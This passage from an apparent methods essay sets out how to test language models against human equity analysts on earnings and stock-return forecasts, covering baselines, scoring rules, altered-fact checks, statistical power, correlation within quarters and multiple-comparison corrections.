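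The baselines for earnings are the consensus, the consensus plus the usual surprise, the result from the same quarter last year, and a regression on accounting figures. The baselines for share prices are a constant 50% probability and a simple rule based on past returns. Zhang and Zhang (2026) complain in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* that many studies compare language models only with one another, although simple trading rules could apparently match some of the reported gains.

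Two analysts assess each company, one alone and one with the model. If each analyst assesses ten companies a quarter, five in each condition, the test needs 40 analysts and up to 1,600 hours of their time per quarter. Random assignment keeps analysts who like AI from all ending up in one condition, which Xue and colleagues could not ensure. The workload should also be the same in both conditions, given their results for busy analysts.

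The combined arm may not perform best. Adding analysts' forecasts to Cao and colleagues' program made it more accurate in 55.8% of cases, and the combination avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors. But in *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), adding analysts' views to an AI system cut its best Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 0.11. Both ratios are the best results from several portfolio methods, so luck may explain part of the gap.

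In both studies, software merged the human and machine views, and no analyst worked with a model. Researchers should therefore also average the separate forecasts of the model and the unaided analyst, which is easy to do. If analysts who use the model can't beat this average, working together has added nothing beyond what averaging achieves.

### Which analysts the model has to beat

Suppose five analysts forecast EPS of $1.80, $1.95, $2.05, $2.10 and $2.30, and the company earns $2.00. They miss by 14 cents on average. The consensus, which is the mean forecast of $2.04, misses by only 4 cents because the high and low forecasts partly cancel out. A model that forecasts $2.08 misses by 8 cents, so it beats the average analyst and three of the five, but loses to the consensus and the two best analysts.

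Cao and colleagues' program was more accurate than 55.9% of analysts' individual target prices from 2001 to 2018, a figure they later revised to 54.5% in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). These figures don't show whether the program beat the analysts' consensus. Much of the program's advantage came from analysts' predictable bias. After the researchers removed that bias statistically, the analysts' forecasts beat the program in 48.2% of cases instead of about 44%, which closed 69% of the gap to 50%.

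The claim that a model beats the best analysts is the hardest to test, because the best record in any one quarter is partly luck. Researchers should use one year's results to choose the best analysts, then compare the model with them the following year.

The winner can also depend on what the test measures. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared AI research agents with analysts at one firm. The analysts had the smallest errors overall and led on revenue and net income, while Google's Gemini did well on EPS. Gemini led in predicting the direction of share prices at three months, and OpenAI's agent led at six. A tester who chose the measure after seeing these results could pick one that favored the analysts, Gemini or OpenAI's agent.

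Published forecasts are also an imperfect record of what analysts believe. In *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Merrill Lynch published research that contradicted its analysts' private views. When a client asked what was interesting about GoTo.com apart from banking fees, the analyst Henry Blodget replied "nothin". He had privately called another company's stock a "powder keg", a view the published reports did not reflect. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

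A model may therefore beat published ratings because analysts' incentives distort those ratings, not because the model has better judgment. In the four-arm test, neither the analysts' employers nor the companies see the analysts' answers. The researchers pay the analysts according to their accuracy scores. They should not offer a prize for first place, because that would reward extreme guesses. An investor who relies on published research may still care more about the comparison with published forecasts.

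### Questions and scores

Everyone fills in the same form. These answers are for an invented retailer:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| EPS for the current quarter, with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time | $1.10, from $0.98 to $1.19 |
| Probability that the shares will return more than the median stock in their sector over twelve months | 57% |
| Recommendation: buy, hold, sell or no view | Buy |
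| Evidence that would reverse the recommendation | Sales at existing stores fall by more than 3% |

A range needs a score that penalizes both misses and excessive width. For an 80% range, a standard choice is

score = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside the range

If the retailer earns $1.22, the score is $0.21 + 10 × $0.03 = $0.51. Lower scores are better, so a range from $0 to $3 would do worse, scoring $3.00, even though it would contain almost any result.

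When each share is compared with the median stock in its sector, guessing scores almost exactly 50%. A sector index would not give the same baseline, because a few very large winners can lift it above most of its members. The form includes a "no view" option because *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a guess rewards false confidence. To stop anyone from answering only easy questions, the researchers still require a probability for every company and report how often each arm declines to recommend.

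A fair comparison has separate questions for earnings and share prices, because someone can know the news and still misjudge how prices will react. In an experiment that Zhang and Zhang describe, people saw the next day's Wall Street Journal front page before betting on the market, yet they got the direction right only 51.5% of the time, and 16% of them lost all their money.

### Altered facts and blind grading

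For the process test, the researchers prepare extra packets for some companies, in which they remove a material fact, change it or make a trivial edit. They compare the answers as in the tests of marginal decision influence, using a new session for each model run and a different analyst for each version. In the instructions, they tell the model and the analysts that some figures are hypothetical. Before the test, a panel of experts agrees which way each change should move the answer, and roughly how far.

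If a change to the packet should move the estimated probability by 10 percentage points, and answers to the same packet have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 36 independent answers per version give an 80% chance of detecting the shift, so this part of the test can produce results within weeks.

Researchers can also test the model's answer to the last question on the form. If the model answers that a 3% fall in existing stores' sales would reverse its "buy" recommendation, they can change the packet to show a 4% fall. If the model still recommends "buy", the condition it gave does not govern its decision.

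Kong and colleagues recommend two other checks. The first is to replace the company's name and look for facts about the real company in the answer. Such facts would show that the model used its memory instead of the documents. The second is to give the model scrambled or irrelevant text, for which the right answer is "no view".

Experts then grade the reasons without knowing who or what wrote them. All answers use the same layout and a limit of 200 words, so length and polish count for less. The graders check whether each claim matches the packet and whether the answer covers the most important facts. They finish grading before the outcomes are known, because people tend to rate reasoning more highly when they know it led to a correct forecast. They also guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't really blind.

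### How many forecasts

Suppose a model is right about 55% of stocks and guessing gets 50%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the number of independent forecasts is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The number rises quickly as the advantage shrinks:

| True accuracy | Independent forecasts needed |
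|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

For predicting whether companies will beat the consensus, the baseline is FactSet's ten-year average of 76%, not 50%.

Forecasts for companies in the same quarter are not independent. If they were, the share of S&P 500 companies beating the consensus would typically vary by about 2 percentage points from quarter to quarter by chance. *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update* (Butters, 2026) reports a share of 76% for the fourth quarter of 2025, with 59% of companies reported. Two quarters later the share reached 87%, which is 9 points above the five-year average, a gap nearly five times the usual chance variation.

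If every two forecasts in a quarter have a correlation of ρ between their scores, m forecasts contain about as much information as

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 200 companies a quarter and the 783 forecasts needed to detect 55% accuracy.

| Correlation within a quarter | Equivalent independent forecasts per quarter | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4 |
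| 0.005 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 82 |

Adding companies hardly helps once the correlation matters. At a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of companies is worth only 50 independent forecasts a quarter. Comparing each stock with its sector lowers the correlation, because a general rise in the market no longer makes every "buy" right, but some correlation remains. The twelve-month question takes even longer to test, because forecasts made in neighboring quarters share nine months of the same market. If only one batch a year counted as independent, collecting 20 batches would take 20 years.

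Ignoring the correlation between answers makes a result look far more certain than it is. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The correction, called clustering, treats each group of related answers as a unit. It works poorly with only a handful of groups, so a four-quarter test with answers grouped by quarter would remain uncertain however many companies it covered.

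### Why investment returns take longer

Investors care most about returns, but returns are even noisier. The information ratio is a strategy's average yearly alpha divided by the volatility of that alpha. A strategy with an alpha of 2% a year and a volatility of 4% has a ratio of 0.5, which most fund managers would be pleased with. After T years, the standard error of the average alpha is its volatility divided by √T, so

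t-statistic = alpha ÷ (volatility ÷ √T) = information ratio × √T

A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With a ratio of 0.5, reaching it requires √T to be 4, which takes 16 years. Even then, a strategy that really has this ratio would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 31 years. Using monthly instead of annual returns doesn't shorten the wait, because average alpha is smaller relative to its volatility over a month than over a year.

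The test should rely mainly on forecasts and treat portfolio returns, after costs, as a secondary result. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a daily cost of 0.1% cuts the yearly return from about 113% to about 65%.

### Paired tests

The model and the analysts assess the same companies, so the researchers can compare their errors company by company. Some companies are hard for everyone to assess, and subtracting one error from the other removes most of the effect of that shared difficulty. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024), for example, used the difference between GPT's and analysts' absolute errors on the same earnings announcement.

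Here are invented errors for five companies, as percentages of the share price:

| Company | Model's error | Analyst's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| E | 1.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

If the two columns of errors are treated as separate samples, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.76, so an advantage of 0.2 looks like chance. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the last column divided by √5, or 0.10, which makes the advantage twice its standard error. Five companies would still be far too few for a conclusion, and real errors are unlikely to match this closely. In a more typical example from Miller, with a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, pairing lowers the number of questions needed from about 1,450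 to 969.

A claim that the model is as good as analysts needs a different test, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they will treat as negligible, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for comparisons between models. If that margin is 0.1% of the share price, a confidence interval for the difference of −0.05% to +0.08% supports the claim. An interval of −0.4% to +0.5% supports neither equality nor a difference.

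### Correcting for many comparisons

If researchers run independent tests on twenty models with no skill at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own limit. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 4, the next below 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on until one fails. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass. The third would have passed alone but fails here because its limit is 0.025. The program *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair of models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

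The count of versions tested has to include those the researchers tried and dropped. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions of an agent. If the researchers run each version five times and keep only the best run, they are choosing from 60 results. They can avoid much of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance.

### What published studies leave out

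Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies of trading with language models, published between 2022 and 2026, for six safeguards, though some safeguards did not apply to every study.

| Safeguard | Studies it applied to | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available and trades took place | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model could remember of the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
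| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of version, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the text of their review, Xu and colleagues count four studies in the last row as fully documented, not six, because they rate FinCon and another system, TiMi, as partial. Either way, no study fully documented any of the other five safeguards. They found no study that corrected for the number of versions tried. Of the ten studies with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

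The developers of the FinMem trading system chose the risk setting that produced the highest return during the test itself. They also reported five repeated runs, which show how much the results vary from run to run but don't remove the advantage of choosing the setting after seeing the returns.

The review relies on what the studies reported, so some researchers may have taken precautions they didn't describe. Xu and colleagues also picked the 18 studies themselves and reran none of them. But Kong and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger review. Of 164 papers on language models in finance, 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias and only 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or disappeared.

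Some researchers object that strict requirements favor rich institutions, because historical data that include failed companies and unrevised figures are expensive. Kong and colleagues reply that a group without such data should make a narrower claim. A live test avoids most of that expense, since the researchers save the documents and the list of companies as they go. But it requires many hours of analysts' time and a long wait for the results.

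### What each result would support

The table assumes that each difference is statistically reliable after the corrections above, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The model beats the average analyst but not the consensus | It forecasts better than a typical analyst with the same documents, but the published consensus is more useful |
| The model beats the consensus but not the consensus plus the usual surprise | It may only be correcting a known bias |
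| The model beats every earnings baseline and responds properly to altered facts | It shows native judgment about near-term earnings for companies like these |
| The model beats every earnings baseline but ignores altered facts | Its forecasts are useful, but their accuracy may not come from weighing the evidence |
| The model responds properly to altered facts but does not beat the baselines | It weighs evidence sensibly, but the test has not shown that its forecasts add anything |
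| The model forecasts earnings well but scores no better than a constant 50% on share returns | It can forecast earnings, but the test has not shown that it can pick stocks |
| Analysts with the model beat both alone and the average of the two | Working together improves judgment |
| Analysts with the model beat unaided analysts but do worse than the model alone | The model helps analysts, but their changes make its forecasts worse |
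| The model and analysts differ by less than the margin set in advance, and so does the whole confidence interval | The model is as good as these analysts on that question |
| The confidence interval includes both a large advantage and a large disadvantage | The test was too small to support any claim about which is better |
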